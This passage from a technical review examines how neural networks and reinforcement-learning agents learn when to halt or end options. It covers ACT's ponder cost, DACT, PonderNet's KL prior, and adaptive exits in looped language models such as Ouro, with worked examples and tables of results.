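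The weight w also creates an opportunity for gaming. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, w is 0.1, and the agent can stay in a state where the bonus is 0.5. With a discount of 0.99, staying there forever earns 0.1 × 0.5/0.01 = 5, while reaching the goal earns at most 0.9 plus the bonuses on the way. The strong task scores suggest that this did not happen in the experiments, but w, like η, has to suit the size of the rewards.

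### Giving neglected options a chance

Two other methods leave β's training on reward in place. *Options of Interest* (2020) changes where the agent is likely to choose an option. It replaces the fixed initiation set with an interest function I(s, o), which the agent learns from reward, and uses it to reweight the policy over options:

new π(o | s) = I(s, o) · π(o | s) / Σ I(s, o′) · π(o′ | s)

If the policy over options picks X 95% of the time and Y 5%, an interest of 0.1 in X and 0.9 in Y changes the split to 68% and 32%. Each option can then specialise in part of the environment.

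But if one option can handle the whole task, giving it high interest everywhere earns as much reward as dividing the task among several options, so the reward doesn't push the interest function to divide it. Klissarov and Precup note in *Flexible Option Learning* (2021) that agents with interest functions had outperformed option-critic agents at controlling simulated bodies, but in their own runs the two options lasted for very different lengths of time by the end of training.

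Klissarov and Precup attribute dominance to a "rich-get-richer" effect. An option that has just improved is more likely to run again, while options that are not running learn nothing. Their method updates every option at each step, weighted by how likely it was to be running. For option o in state s, after option o⁻ brought the agent there, the weight is

β(s, o⁻) · π(o | s) + (1 − β(s, o⁻)) · 1[o = o⁻]

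When the method learns option values, it also corrects for differences in how likely each option was to take the same action.

In FourRooms, averaged over 50 runs, the method matched option-critic's performance in about half as many episodes. It also kept its advantage over interest functions as the number of options grew. The table shows average returns on a MuJoCo task in which a two-legged robot has to stand up.

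| Number of options | All options updated | Interest functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 617 | 326 |
| 4 | 574 | 238 |
| 8 | 535 | 212 |

Adding options still lowered both methods' scores. On two other MuJoCo tasks, both of the new agent's options lasted many steps, but their durations varied widely between runs. Klissarov and Precup acknowledge that some random seeds and learning rates still produced degenerate solutions.

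The weights are a likely reason. If X is running with a β of 0.2 and the policy over options picks X 90% of the time, X gets a weight of 0.98 and Y gets 0.02. If X's β falls to 0, Y's weight does too, and Y stops learning. The method can slow one option's rise to dominance, but it does little for the others after that.

### Does separating the objectives avoid a sensitive trade-off?

Harutyunyan and colleagues say that separating termination from reward "bypasses the need for sensitive trade-off parameters". This is correct in a narrow sense, because the Termination Critic has no coefficient that weighs terminations against reward, and multiplying all rewards by ten would not directly change its objective for β. The later methods mostly introduced new settings of their own.

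| Method | What β learns from | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Termination Critic | Predictability of end states | Separate learning rate for β |
| Infomax | Mutual information between options and end states | Weights for trying less-used options, diverse actions and a variable β; in MuJoCo, a limit on each change in β |
| Diversity-enriched | Differences in options' behaviour | Weight w on the diversity bonus |
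| Interest functions | Reward | No weight between objectives |
| Updating all options | Reward | Probability of updating all options instead of one |

Kanagawa and Kaneko rewarded variation in β because it could otherwise saturate at 0 or 1, as it had in charged agents. They set the weight on diverse actions to 0.04 in the grid world and 0.004 in the physics simulations. The term this weight controls helped in both versions of Four Rooms but hurt in billiards.

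The probability in the last row seems to need less careful tuning. Klissarov and Precup used one value for all tasks within each set of experiments. On a task where a car must climb a hill, performance rose almost steadily with the probability. In FourRooms, however, always updating every option made the options more alike.

Removing reward from β's training can also lower the agent's return. Suppose an option runs along a corridor of 20 cells and always ends at the far end, but the goal is now five steps inside a side room whose door is at cell 10. An agent trained for predictability carries on to the far end, because stopping at the door would add a second end state. It then has to walk back, which adds 20 steps. With a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.99, stopping at the door is worth about 0.95 and carrying on about 0.78. An agent with a deliberation cost η would learn to stop at the door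 unless η was above 0.17.

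## Adaptive computation time: a ponder cost that is hard to set

Setting a charge on computation is hard for networks that learn when to halt, much as it is for agents with options. Most later work on such networks builds on Graves's adaptive computation time (ACT). ACT's charge, called the ponder cost, is always within one step of the number of steps the network takes. But it changes in jumps that training doesn't account for, and researchers who adopted ACT have found the ponder cost's coefficient, τ, hard to set or, in one case, almost without effect.

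### How the network decides when to stop

For each element of a sequence, a recurrent network with ACT goes through these steps:

1. The network updates its internal state. An extra input marks the first update, so the network can tell a new element from a repeat.
2. An extra output unit computes a halting score h, between 0 and 1, from the new state.
3. The network adds this score to the earlier ones for the same element. If the total is below 1 − ε, it takes another step. Graves set ε to 0.01, so a single score of 0.99 is enough to stop.
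4. Otherwise the network stops. N is the number of steps it took, and the remainder R is 1 minus the sum of all scores before the last.
5. The network averages the states from all N steps, and likewise the outputs. Each step's weight is its score, except that the last step gets R, so the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. They total 0.8 after three steps and 1.3 after four, so N is 4, R is 0.2 and the weights are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. The ponder cost for this element is N + R, or 4.2, and training minimises

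prediction error + τ · Σ (N + R)

where the sum runs over the elements of the sequence. The designer wants to reduce N, but N is a whole number and a small change in a score usually leaves it the same, so it has no useful gradient. R does change smoothly with the scores.

The averaging assumes that a blend of several states is a sensible state. Graves expected training to concentrate nearly all the weight on one step, which would make the assumption harmless. Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017), in *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*, checked this in image networks with a version of ACT. They stopped each computation at the first step with a score above 0.5 and used only that step's output. Accuracy fell by at least 5%, so those networks depended on the blend.

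### What training does to the scores

Raising the score of an earlier step n moves weight to it from the last step and lowers R by the same amount. The gradient for that score therefore has two parts:

(change in error as weight moves from the last step to step n) − τ

In the example, raising the second score from 0.3 to 0.31 lowers R to 0.19 and the ponder cost to 4.19. Training therefore raises the score unless moving the weight increases the error at a rate above τ.

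Without a charge, only the first part remains. The last step has had the most computation, so its output is usually the best, as Figurnov, Collins and colleagues (2016) explain in *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks*. Giving that output more weight means lowering the earlier scores. The total then takes longer to reach the threshold, so the network takes more steps and ends up pondering for as long as it can.

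Two settings keep the computation short early in training, when the network has not yet learned to use the halting unit. Graves gave the unit a starting bias of 1, which puts the first scores near 0.73 and stops the network after about two steps. He also capped the number of steps, N, at 100 in most tasks and at 20 in the addition task, where some networks ran for very many steps at first. All his networks ended up using far fewer steps than the cap allowed.

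The last step's score gets no training signal from either the charge or the prediction error, because the step's weight is R for any score that brings the total to the threshold. In the example, the fourth score could be 0.2 or 0.9 with the same result. This does little harm in a network that takes several steps, because the halting unit uses the same parameters at every step and still learns from the earlier scores.

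But if the network stops after one step on every input, the first step is also the last, and the halting unit gets no gradient. The prediction error can then no longer lower the halting scores, even if a second step would help. The network will keep stopping after one step unless the scores drift, which they may do because they depend on a state that the rest of training keeps changing.

### Where the charge and the computation part ways

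*Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* illustrates the jumps with an example in which only the first score varies. The second, third and fourth scores are each 1/3, and the threshold is taken here as exactly 1.

| First score | Steps taken | R | Ponder cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.33 | 4.33 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 0.03 | 4.03 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 0.07 | 3.07 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 0.33 | 2.33 |

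As the first score rises from 0 towards 1/3, the charge falls from 4.33 to 4.0 while the network still takes four steps. At 1/3, the first three scores together reach the threshold, so the network stops after three steps and the charge drops to 3.33.

Graves treats N as constant when he computes the gradient, so the gradient includes the slope but not the jump. Between 0 and 1/3 the charge falls by 1, three times as much as the slope alone would give. Training therefore rewards the network for lowering R, which saves no computation, but not for dropping a step. *PonderNet* calls the gradient biased because the charge affects training only through the last step.

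The same ponder cost can also result from different amounts of computation. Three steps with scores of 0, 0 and 1 have a ponder cost of 4, and four steps with a tiny remainder have almost the same cost. One step always has R = 1 and a ponder cost of 2, while two steps with a first score of 0.98 have a ponder cost of 2.02, so halving the computation would reduce the network's penalty by only 0.02τ.

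This measured charge can fall without any fall in computation, but R is never above 1, so the discrepancy is less than one step per input. The discrepancy has no such limit when the charge is on the expected number of steps, so Graves's networks could "cheat" by running on to a late step with very little weight and producing much larger states and outputs there to make it count. With weights of 0.98 and 0.02, a late output 500 times the size of the first contributes about ten times as much to the average. If the late step is the sixth, the ponder cost N + R is 6.02, so the trick does not avoid that charge.

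The network in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) does charge for the expected step, but it always runs every step. The charge is meant to measure how much the prediction relies on late processing, and the paper doesn't claim that a low charge saves computation.

### Graves's experiments

Graves tried ACT on four artificial tasks with τ between 0.0001 and 1, and on text with τ between 0.001 and 1. He trained 20 networks at each value.

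In the parity task, the network receives 64 numbers at once, some of them 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and must determine whether the number of 1s is odd. Without ACT, its error was almost 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. With τ at 0.03 or below, the mean error was under 5%, and the more successful networks took more steps on inputs with more non-zero numbers. When τ was too high, the networks showed halting collapse, taking roughly the same number of steps on every input, with errors rising sharply on the harder ones. Networks with the same low τ varied widely in how many steps they took to solve the task.

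The logic task applies a chain of one to ten logic gates to a pair of bits. Without ACT, about 20% of sequences contained a mistake. With ACT and τ at 0.01 or below, almost none did. At higher τ, the number of steps fell to one and the networks behaved exactly like those without ACT. Networks with the lowest τ mostly took five or six steps, close to the average number of gates, but some took more than ten steps to evaluate a single gate. At τ = 0.0001, ten unnecessary steps add only 0.001 to the objective, so training puts little pressure on the network to remove them.

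The networks, by contrast, solved the addition task at every τ in the range, and those with a higher τ needed fewer training examples. The most efficient networks took about one step per digit. A τ of 0.1, for example, was harmless for addition but far too high for the logic task.

In sorting, ACT roughly halved the error, from 12% to 6%, but the best networks used about nine times as much computation. In text prediction, where the network guesses the next character of Wikipedia pages, ACT made little difference to the error at any τ. The networks took few steps overall, but took more at spaces and more still at commas and full stops. They took no extra steps at random ID numbers, which are hard to predict but which extra computation would not make easier. Like the toy agent with two inputs, these networks used more steps where extra computation helped, which was not always where the problem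 was hardest.

Graves names automatic adjustment of τ as an important direction for future work.

### Adapting or just repeating?

Graves compared ACT with networks that take one step per input, but ACT both takes more steps and varies their number. To separate these effects, Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a network that repeats every input a fixed number of times and keeps only the last state. They followed Graves's set-up for parity and addition, but with a higher learning rate and without his parallel training, and counted a task as solved at 98% accuracy.

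| Network | Parity: updates to solve | Parity: steps per input | Addition: updates to solve | Addition: steps per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Not solved | 1 | Not solved | 1 |
| ACT, τ = 0.1 | Not solved | 1.00 | Not solved | 1.01 |
| ACT, τ = 0.01 | 53,000 | 1.81 | 899,000 | 5.08 |
| ACT, τ = 0.005 | 356,000 | 2.03 | 988,000 | 6.74 |
| ACT, τ = 0.001 | 55,000 | 2.04 | Not solved | 11.91 |
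| Fixed, 2 steps | 22,000 | 2 | Not solved | 2 |
| Fixed, 3 steps | 49,000 | 3 | 997,000 | 3 |
| Fixed, 5 steps | 27,000 | 5 | 514,000 | 5 |
| Fixed, 8 steps | 26,000 | 8 | 576,000 | 8 |

Repetition alone can solve both tasks, and the best fixed network learned each of them in well under two thirds of the updates that the best ACT network needed. Three repetitions were enough to add numbers of up to five digits, so the task does not require the one step per digit that Graves observed in his networks. Fixed repetition also solved addition in fewer steps than ACT. Fojo and colleagues say the same of both tasks, but on parity ACT with τ = 0.01 averaged 1.81 steps, while the smallest working fixed network took 2.

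The designer still has to choose the number of repetitions, and two work for parity but not for addition. Fojo and colleagues argue that this number is at least easier to understand than τ. Their evidence covers only two artificial tasks, with one result per setting, and the results look noisy. On parity, lowering τ from 0.01 to 0.005 makes learning nearly seven times slower, but lowering it again to 0.001 restores the original speed.

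The table also suggests that one step was the wrong choice for parity at τ = 0.1. Taking one step has a ponder cost of 2, which adds 0.2 to the objective. Taking two has a ponder cost of at most 3, which adds at most 0.3. A network that guesses has an average prediction error of ln 2, about 0.69. The fixed network reached 98% accuracy with two steps, where the prediction error might be around 0.1. The total is then about 0.4 for two steps and 0.89 for one. If the error and the ponder penalty are both averages per input, τ would have to be near 0.6 for one step to become the better choice.

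So the collapse at 0.1 is a training failure. Early in training, the second step adds nothing useful and the charge pushes the first halting score up. Once that score reaches 0.99 on every input, the halting unit stops learning.

The two failures on the addition task probably have the same general cause, since Graves's networks solved it at both values of τ. He trained each network for about 16 million updates, using 16 parallel workers. The network that failed at τ = 0.001 was taking nearly 12 steps per input, and Fojo and colleagues found that their fixed networks also became unstable with too many repetitions.

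*Beyond Memorization* (2025) is more favorable to adaptive computation. It compared ACT with a fixed three iterations, chosen to match the highest average that ACT reached, and concluded that adapting the number of steps may find a better number or do equally well with fewer.

### Images: units that never get used

Figurnov and colleagues applied ACT to ResNet-101, an image-recognition network with four blocks of 3, 4, 23 and 3 units. Each unit slightly corrects the previous unit's output, and ACT sets how many units run in each block.

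The units have separate weights, unlike the steps of a recurrent network, which creates what Figurnov and colleagues call the dead residual unit problem. The last units in a block get too little training to be useful. Skipping them saves more in ponder cost than they could at first contribute to accuracy, so the network skips them and they get little chance to improve. The researchers observed that dead units can recover during training, but very slowly. A better network exists but is hard to reach through training, as with the toy input where computation helps only after five steps.

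To fix this, they set the starting bias to −3, where Graves had used +1 to keep early computation short. A bias of −3 puts the first scores near 0.05, so the network runs about 21 units in a long block. They also initialized the network with the weights of an ordinary trained ResNet so that the late units were useful from the beginning.

For comparison, they trained fixed networks with the same average number of units in each block, rounded to a whole number. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and how much the number of units varied between images.

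| τ | Units run in the third block (of 23) | ACT accuracy | Fixed network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 17.9 ± 2.8 | 75.37% | 75.88% |
| 0.001 | 13.7 ± 2.7 | 75.05% | 75.69% |
| 0.005 | 5.9 ± 0.5 | 73.95% | 74.34% |
| 0.01 | 3.3 ± 0.4 | 73.11% | 73.03% |

Raising τ steadily reduces computation, so the charge works in that sense, but the fixed network was more accurate at three of the four settings. At τ = 0.005 and below, ACT ran practically every unit in every block except the third on every image. At 0.005 even the third block varied by only half a unit, so halting had nearly collapsed.

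The spatial version of ACT halts separately at each position in the image, so it can stop early on the background and continue on an object. On images of the training size, it performed about as well as fixed networks that did about the same amount of computation. On larger images, it beat them at all three values of τ, by 0.35 to 0.82 percentage points.

The gain was clearer in object detection, where large parts of an image are often background. With 56% of the full network's computation, the spatial version scored 27.6 on the standard measure of detection accuracy. A smaller fixed network, ResNet-50, scored 25.6 with 47%, and the full network scored 29.2. Adaptivity seems worthwhile where the need for computation varies a lot within one input. These savings are in arithmetic operations, and reducing running time as well requires special code that skips the inactive positions.

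### Text: from five steps to one

In *Learning to Reason with Adaptive Computation*, Neumann, Stenetorp and Riedel (2016) used ACT in a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The network took five steps on average and reached 82.7% accuracy. Versions with a fixed number of steps reached 76.2% with two, 81.7% with four and 81.0% with eight. These versions reused settings tuned for the adaptive one, which may explain its small advantage over the best of them. A simpler model without repeated steps reached 83.8% in Neumann and colleagues' own implementation, with fewer than half as many parameters.

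The network very rarely stopped after one step, even under a high charge. Neumann and colleagues still describe the charge as difficult to set, because the best value changed when they used a different kind of network to read the sentences. They tried four values from 0.00005 to 0.001, and the highest did best, so a higher value might have done better.

One-step halting did appear when Zhang and Klabjan (2018), in *Layer Flexible Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, changed how ACT carries information forward. Plain ACT averages the states from all its steps into one. Their network keeps a separate state for each step, like a network with a variable number of layers, and passes these states to the next element of the sequence using learned weights.

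They took τ from Graves's experiments instead of tuning it. On Wikipedia text they used 0.06, which they describe as his optimised value, although the network whose pauses Graves illustrates had a τ of 0.006. After training, only 0.03% of training sequences and 0.16% of test sequences contained any character on which their network took more than one step.

The network nevertheless predicted text 11.9% better than plain ACT, which was hardly better than an ordinary recurrent network. It almost always took one step per prediction, so its ability to take more is unlikely to explain the improvement. The new way of passing states forward is a more likely explanation. Zhang and Klabjan reach a similar conclusion about part of their results on financial data, where their network also took one step per prediction.

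One step may have been the best choice. If the prediction error is measured in nats, a full second step on a character has to reduce it by up to 0.06 nats (about 0.09 bits) to offset the penalty, and Graves had found little benefit from extra steps on the same kind of text. If one step was best, the network responded correctly to the penalty, and any fault lies in τ, which nobody had tuned for the task. Training a version that always takes two steps and scoring it on the same penalised objective would settle whether one step was best.

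### A charge that made no difference

Eyzaguirre and Soto (2020), in *Differentiable Adaptive Computation Time for Visual Reasoning*, found that changing τ or removing the charge barely changed the average number of steps. They added ACT to MAC, a network that answers questions about images in a fixed number of reasoning steps, usually 12. They trained versions with six values of τ and one with no charge on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes and questions. The version with no charge averaged 3.2 steps and answered 95.8% of questions correctly, while an ordinary 12-step MAC reached 98.6%.

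With τ = 0, the objective does not penalize longer thinking, which was possible and more accurate. The network should therefore have pondered for longer, as Graves expected, but it did not, which is a clear training failure. Eyzaguirre and Soto blame the jumps in ACT, which they say make the gradients noisy. The starting point may also matter, because they gave the halting unit no bias. Its scores therefore began near 0.5, and the network stopped after two or three steps and stayed roughly there.

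Their alternative, DACT, removes the jumps. Each step n produces its own answer yₙ and an uncertainty hₙ between 0 and 1, so a low h now means that the network is ready to stop. The product of the uncertainties so far, pₙ = h₁ · h₂ · … · hₙ, limits how much later steps can change the answer. The running answer is

aₙ = pₙ₋₁ · yₙ + (1 − pₙ₋₁) · aₙ₋₁

with p₀ = 1, and the charge is τ times the sum of the pₙ. In training, the network runs every step, so the charge changes smoothly with every h. In use, it stops when no sequence of later answers could put the second-ranked answer ahead of the first.

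Suppose nine steps remain, the leading answer has probability 0.8 and the runner-up has 0.1. If p is 0.01, the leader can fall only to 0.8 × 0.99⁹, about 0.73, and the runner-up can rise to at most 0.1 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.19, so the network stops. If p is 0.1, the leader can fall to 0.31 and the bound on the runner-up rises to 1.0, so the network continues.

The charge is again a proxy for computation, but an agent can't evade it by giving a late step a tiny weight and making up for that with a huge output, because the answers are probabilities between 0 and 1.

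On CLEVR, DACT took fewer steps as τ rose and more steps on harder question types. It was more accurate than fixed networks with similar computation, and a version that could take up to 15 steps reached 98.72%, the best result of any network Eyzaguirre and Soto tested. The ACT versions did not outperform fixed networks with equivalent computation.

They repeated the comparison on GQA, which uses real photographs, with a maximum of four steps. DACT took 3.69 steps at τ = 0.001 and 1.63 at τ = 0.05. ACT took between 1.99 and 2.31 steps, and it took more at τ = 0.0001 than with no charge. But a fixed two-step network answered 77.51% of questions correctly, slightly more than the best adaptive version, which reached 77.35%. A charge that successfully controls the number of steps helps little when all the questions need about the same number.

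### What later designers did with ACT

Some recent networks still use ACT. *RD-ViT* (2026) uses it to outline structures in heart images and reports that the average number of iterations fell from about 2.6 to 1.4 during training, with three or four near boundaries and one or two elsewhere. It attributes the drop to a charge with a coefficient of 0.01. As printed, the charge is the sum of the halting probabilities, which gets smaller when the network is slower to stop, so either the formula is a misprint or something other than the charge reduced the iterations. The 5.7-fold saving that *RD-ViT* gives is 8 possible iterations divided by 1.4, not a measured time saving.

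*Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) describes a broader trend away from adaptive halting among designs that apply the same layers repeatedly. *LT2* (2026), which builds language models of that kind, warns that a small change in the ponder cost can switch a model from stopping after one iteration on every token to running up to the limit on every token. It attributes this to how the gradients of the ponder cost and the prediction error interact. Tokens that stop at different times are also harder to process together efficiently. *LT2* therefore uses a fixed number of iterations throughout pre-training and leaves a stable version of ACT to future work.

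## PonderNet, looped language models and recursive puzzle solvers: other ways to train halting

A network with ACT stops when a running total of scores reaches a threshold, which makes its training signal change abruptly. *PonderNet*, from researchers at DeepMind, replaces the threshold with random halting. It also replaces the ponder cost, whose coefficient τ is hard to set, with a penalty for departing from a halting pattern that the designer chooses in advance. Researchers have since used versions of this penalty to train language models that reuse their layers. In 2026, researchers found that some of these models stopped at nearly the same point whatever the input, and that others stopped after the first pass.

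### Halting as a random event

At each step, PonderNet produces a prediction and a halting probability h, the chance of stopping now if it has not stopped earlier. The probability of stopping at exactly step n is therefore

pₙ = hₙ · (1 − h₁) · … · (1 − hₙ₋₁)

With halting probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the network stops after one step with probability 0.2, after two with 0.4 and after three with 0.36. It goes on to a fourth step with probability 0.04. In use, the network makes a random draw at each step and answers with the prediction from the step where it stops. In training, it runs many steps and minimises

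Σ pₙ · Lₙ + ρ · KL(p ‖ g)

Here Lₙ is the prediction error at step n, and g is the prior, the designer's chosen halting pattern. PonderNet uses a geometric prior, gₙ = a · (1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹, the pattern of a network that stops with the same probability a at every step and so takes 1/a steps on average. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pₙ · ln(pₙ/gₙ), measures how far p is from g and is zero only when they are identical. The weight ρ sets how much this divergence counts. Most of the papers write the weight as β, but it is unrelated to an option's termination function, which is also written β.

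ACT averages the predictions from different steps, whereas PonderNet averages their errors. In PonderNet, a late step with a tiny weight and a huge output can't make up for a wrong early prediction, so a step with most of the weight has to be right on its own.

### The forerunner: a prior that charges for each step

*Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (Figurnov et al., 2017) had already treated the number of steps as a random variable with a truncated geometric prior. Its training objective adds the log of the prior to the usual measure of fit. Each further step lowers the log of a geometric prior by the same amount, τ, so the prior acts as a penalty of τ times the expected number of steps. Setting τ to 0.223 corresponds to a prior that halts with probability 0.2 at each step.

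Graves's networks learned to exploit a penalty on expected steps. Figurnov and colleagues avoided this by drawing a random stopping point during training, so that the output comes almost entirely from one step. They tried two ways to get a gradient through the random draw. REINFORCE, which estimates gradients from the outcomes of random trials, worked with up to 84 halting decisions per image, but accuracy fell quickly beyond that. A smoothed version of the draw worked with all 1,344 decisions, where its gradients had about a hundredth of the variance of REINFORCE's. On CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, the smoothed version matched ACT's trade-off between accuracy and computation.

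The KL penalty in PonderNet contains the same charge, plus a bonus. Ignoring the upper limit on steps, it equals

KL(p ‖ g) = −ln a − ln(1 − a) · (E[n] − 1) − H(p)

The first term is a constant, and the second adds a fixed penalty for each expected step after the first (0.223 if a is 0.2). H(p) is the entropy of the stopping distribution, which is 0 if the network always stops at the same step and grows as the stopping point becomes less predictable. Figurnov and colleagues left the entropy out because they wanted a single best number of steps for each input. Their trained network can stop at the first step with a halting probability above 0.5.

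### What the KL penalty charges for

The table gives the penalty, before multiplication by ρ, for a prior that halts with probability 0.2 at each step and so takes five steps on average.

| Halting behaviour | Mean steps | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Always stops at step 1 | 1 | 1.61 |
| Always stops at step 5 | 5 | 2.50 |
| Always stops at step 10 | 10 | 3.62 |
| Stops at step 1 on easy inputs and step 9 on hard ones, half of each | 5 | 2.50 |
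| Stops with probability 0.2 at every step, on every input | 5 | 0 |

A network that matches its effort perfectly to the input incurs the same penalty as one that always takes five steps. The penalty is lowest when the network copies the prior on every input, which is a randomised form of halting collapse. Copying the prior incurs a smaller penalty than always stopping at once, although it uses five times as much computation.

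The prediction error is the only part of the objective that pushes against this. If the errors Lₙ on an input are fixed, the best stopping distribution is

pₙ ∝ gₙ · exp(−Lₙ/ρ)

PonderNet's experiments use ρ = 0.01, so even small differences in error matter. Suppose the error on a hard input is 0.69 for the first three steps and 0.05 from the fourth step on. The exponential factor is then about e⁶⁴ times smaller for the first three steps than for later ones, so the network should almost never stop there. From the fourth step on, it should follow the prior, which gives an average of eight steps. On an easy input whose error is 0.05 from the start, the factors are all equal, so the best distribution is the prior, with an average of five steps.

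The network therefore adapts, taking three more steps on the hard input than on the easy one. But it takes four more steps than necessary on both, because putting all the probability on one stopping point would lose the entropy bonus. *PonderNet* presents spreading out the stopping points as an advantage, since it encourages the network to explore and may help it generalise. The designer also doesn't have to weigh computation directly against error.

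### PonderNet's results and its untested setting

PonderNet was more accurate than ACT on the parity task from the ACT experiments, and it took fewer steps. In a harder version, the networks trained on vectors of 96 numbers with 1 to 48 non-zero entries, then were tested on vectors with 49 to 96 non-zero entries. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate over ten random seeds, while ACT did no better than guessing. PonderNet took about five steps on these test vectors, almost twice as many as on vectors like those in training.

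The other tests compared PonderNet with published results for the Universal Transformer, a network that applies the same layer repeatedly and uses ACT to decide when to stop. Both solved all 20 of the simple question-answering tasks in bAbI, but PonderNet took 1,658 steps in total, compared with 10,161 for the Universal Transformer. Their average errors were 0.15% and 0.29%, a difference well within the variation between runs. In paired associative inference, a network sees only that A goes with B and B with C, and must infer that A goes with C. PonderNet's accuracy was 97.86%, compared with 85.60% for the Universal Transformer and 98.26% for MEMO, a network built for this task.

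*PonderNet* describes its method as robust to the choice of prior. Of the ten values the researchers tried for the prior's halting probability, from just above 0 to 1, only 0.9 made the network fail at parity. At 0.1, the prior averages ten steps, but the network settled on about three. The comparison networks with ACT solved the task at only a few of the 20 values of τ that the researchers tried. All 20 were at or below 0.02, a range that had worked for Graves's own networks, so differences in training probably account for part of ACT's poor results.

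The experiments kept the weight ρ at 0.01 throughout, so they don't show that a designer can choose ρ freely. At that weight, the penalty for always stopping at step 10 under the prior in the table is only 0.036, while solving parity lowers the error by up to 0.69, so it isn't surprising that the choice of prior mattered little.

The one failure, at a prior of 0.9, also came from training. With that prior, the penalty for always taking three steps would have been about 0.05, far less than the error removed. But if the network starts near the prior, the third step has a weight of only 0.009 in the loss, so the network learns very slowly to make that step useful.

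Random stopping causes a different problem when the network is in use. If a network copies a prior of 0.2, the number of steps it takes on a single input has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so luck can decide whether it thinks for long enough. Nikita Balagansky and Daniil Gavrilov reported in *PALBERT* (2022) that this variation significantly hurt accuracy when they added PonderNet's method to a pre-trained language model. They replaced the random draw with a fixed rule that stops the network at the first layer where the accumulated probability of having stopped reaches a threshold. With the probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.36 from the earlier example, a threshold of 0.5 always stops the network at step 2.

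### Ouro: a prior with no preference for short computation

A looped language model runs the same stack of layers several times over each token (a word or piece of a word), so it can do the work of a deeper model with fewer parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and run up to four loops. An exit gate produces a halting probability after each loop, and the model stops according to the threshold rule from *PALBERT*.

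Without a penalty, the gate moves all its probability to the last loop. More loops usually lower the error, so training shifts probability towards later loops. Those loops then receive more of the training signal and improve further, which shifts more probability to them. Ouro counteracts this with an entropy bonus, which has the same effect as a KL penalty with a uniform prior. With four loops, the penalty is ln 4 − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the gate's distribution over loops. The penalty is zero if the gate gives each loop a probability of 1/4, and 1.39 if it puts all the probability on any one loop.

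This penalty does not discourage extra computation, since always stopping after one loop incurs the same penalty as always running four. Zhu and colleagues chose the uniform prior so that exits would depend on the difficulty of the input, not on a general preference for stopping early. In a smaller model of 776 million parameters, the uniform prior gave a lower and steadier training loss than nine geometric priors, and the gap widened as the geometric priors favoured earlier exits. It also gave better accuracy for the same average number of loops.

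A price on computation comes in at a second stage of training, when Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the gate. For each token, they measure how much the latest loop reduced the error and turn this improvement I into a target probability of continuing:

w = σ(50 · (I − 0.005))

The function σ is the sigmoid. An improvement of 0.005 gives a target of 0.5, so 0.005 acts as the threshold for running another loop. If the error falls by 0.05, the target is 0.90. If it doesn't fall at all, the target is still 0.44, which is the minimum because improvement can't be negative in this formula. The paper describes targets near 0 as the signal to exit, but the gate is never trained on targets that low. The rule also ignores a gain that would appear only two loops later.

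On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scores 60.4% with two loops on every question and 66.7% with three. The gate reached 66% at an average of 2.5 loops with the second stage of training, and about 64% without it. Zhu and colleagues say that even the gate without that stage substantially outperforms a fixed number of loops, but tossing a coin between two and three loops for each question would score about 63.6%. Most of the benefit of adapting the number of loops therefore seems to come from the second stage, where the gate learns from measured improvements. A simple rule that stops when the model's internal state changes little between loops came within 1 to 2 points of the fully trained gate.

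### Exits that save no computation and hardly vary

The released Ouro program runs all four loops on every token, whatever the gate's output. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) reports that the gate only selects which loop's result to use for the prediction, so exiting after two loops saves no computation. The average exit loop, as a measure of computation, can therefore fall while the actual amount stays the same.

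In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) explain why skipping the loops is difficult. To process a token, a language model uses stored results for all earlier tokens, and Ouro stores a separate set for each loop. If an early token stops after two loops, a later token in its fourth loop has no fourth-loop results to use from that early token. Mishra and colleagues let the later token use the results from the last loop the early token completed. This works on the released models without further training and saves up to 30% of the computation and memory at about the same accuracy.

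Mishra and colleagues also looked at how many loops Ouro's tokens go through before exiting. Almost none exited after one loop. Most exited after two or three, depending on the threshold, and usually after the same number as the previous token. Changing the threshold mostly shifted the exit points of all the tokens together. They conclude that Ouro behaves roughly like a model with a fixed, lower number of loops.

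The variation that remains may still be useful. The 1.4-billion-parameter model averaged 35.8% with two loops and 60.5% with three on four tests where it writes out its answers. With early exits at an average of 2.63 loops, it scored 58.0%, while choosing two or three loops at random for each question, with the same average, would give about 51%. This doesn't prove that the gate picks the right tokens, because running a random selection of tokens through more loops might also help.

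Mishra and colleagues attribute the uniform exits to the penalty, which applies to each token separately. To fix this, they apply it to the average stopping distribution of all tokens in a training batch. The table compares the two versions for four loops and a uniform prior.

| Exit pattern | Penalty on each token | Penalty on the batch average |
|---|---|---|
| Every token has probability 1/4 of exiting at each loop | 0 | 0 |
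| Each token has a definite exit, with a quarter of tokens at each loop | 1.39 | 0 |
| Every token exits after loop 3 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The original penalty is as high for a gate that sends easy tokens out early and hard ones late as for one that sends every token out at the same loop. The repaired penalty applies only to the second gate. A gate that copies the prior on every token still incurs no penalty, so any pressure towards definite exits rather than random ones has to come from the prediction error.

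To test the repair, Mishra and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models from scratch on 20 billion tokens. The models averaged about three loops with either penalty. Nearly all tokens exited after the same loop with the original penalty, while exits ranged from the first loop to the fourth with the repaired one. In the few samples they inspected, the tokens that exited early were easy ones such as commas and spaces. It isn't known whether this carries over to models of Ouro's size.

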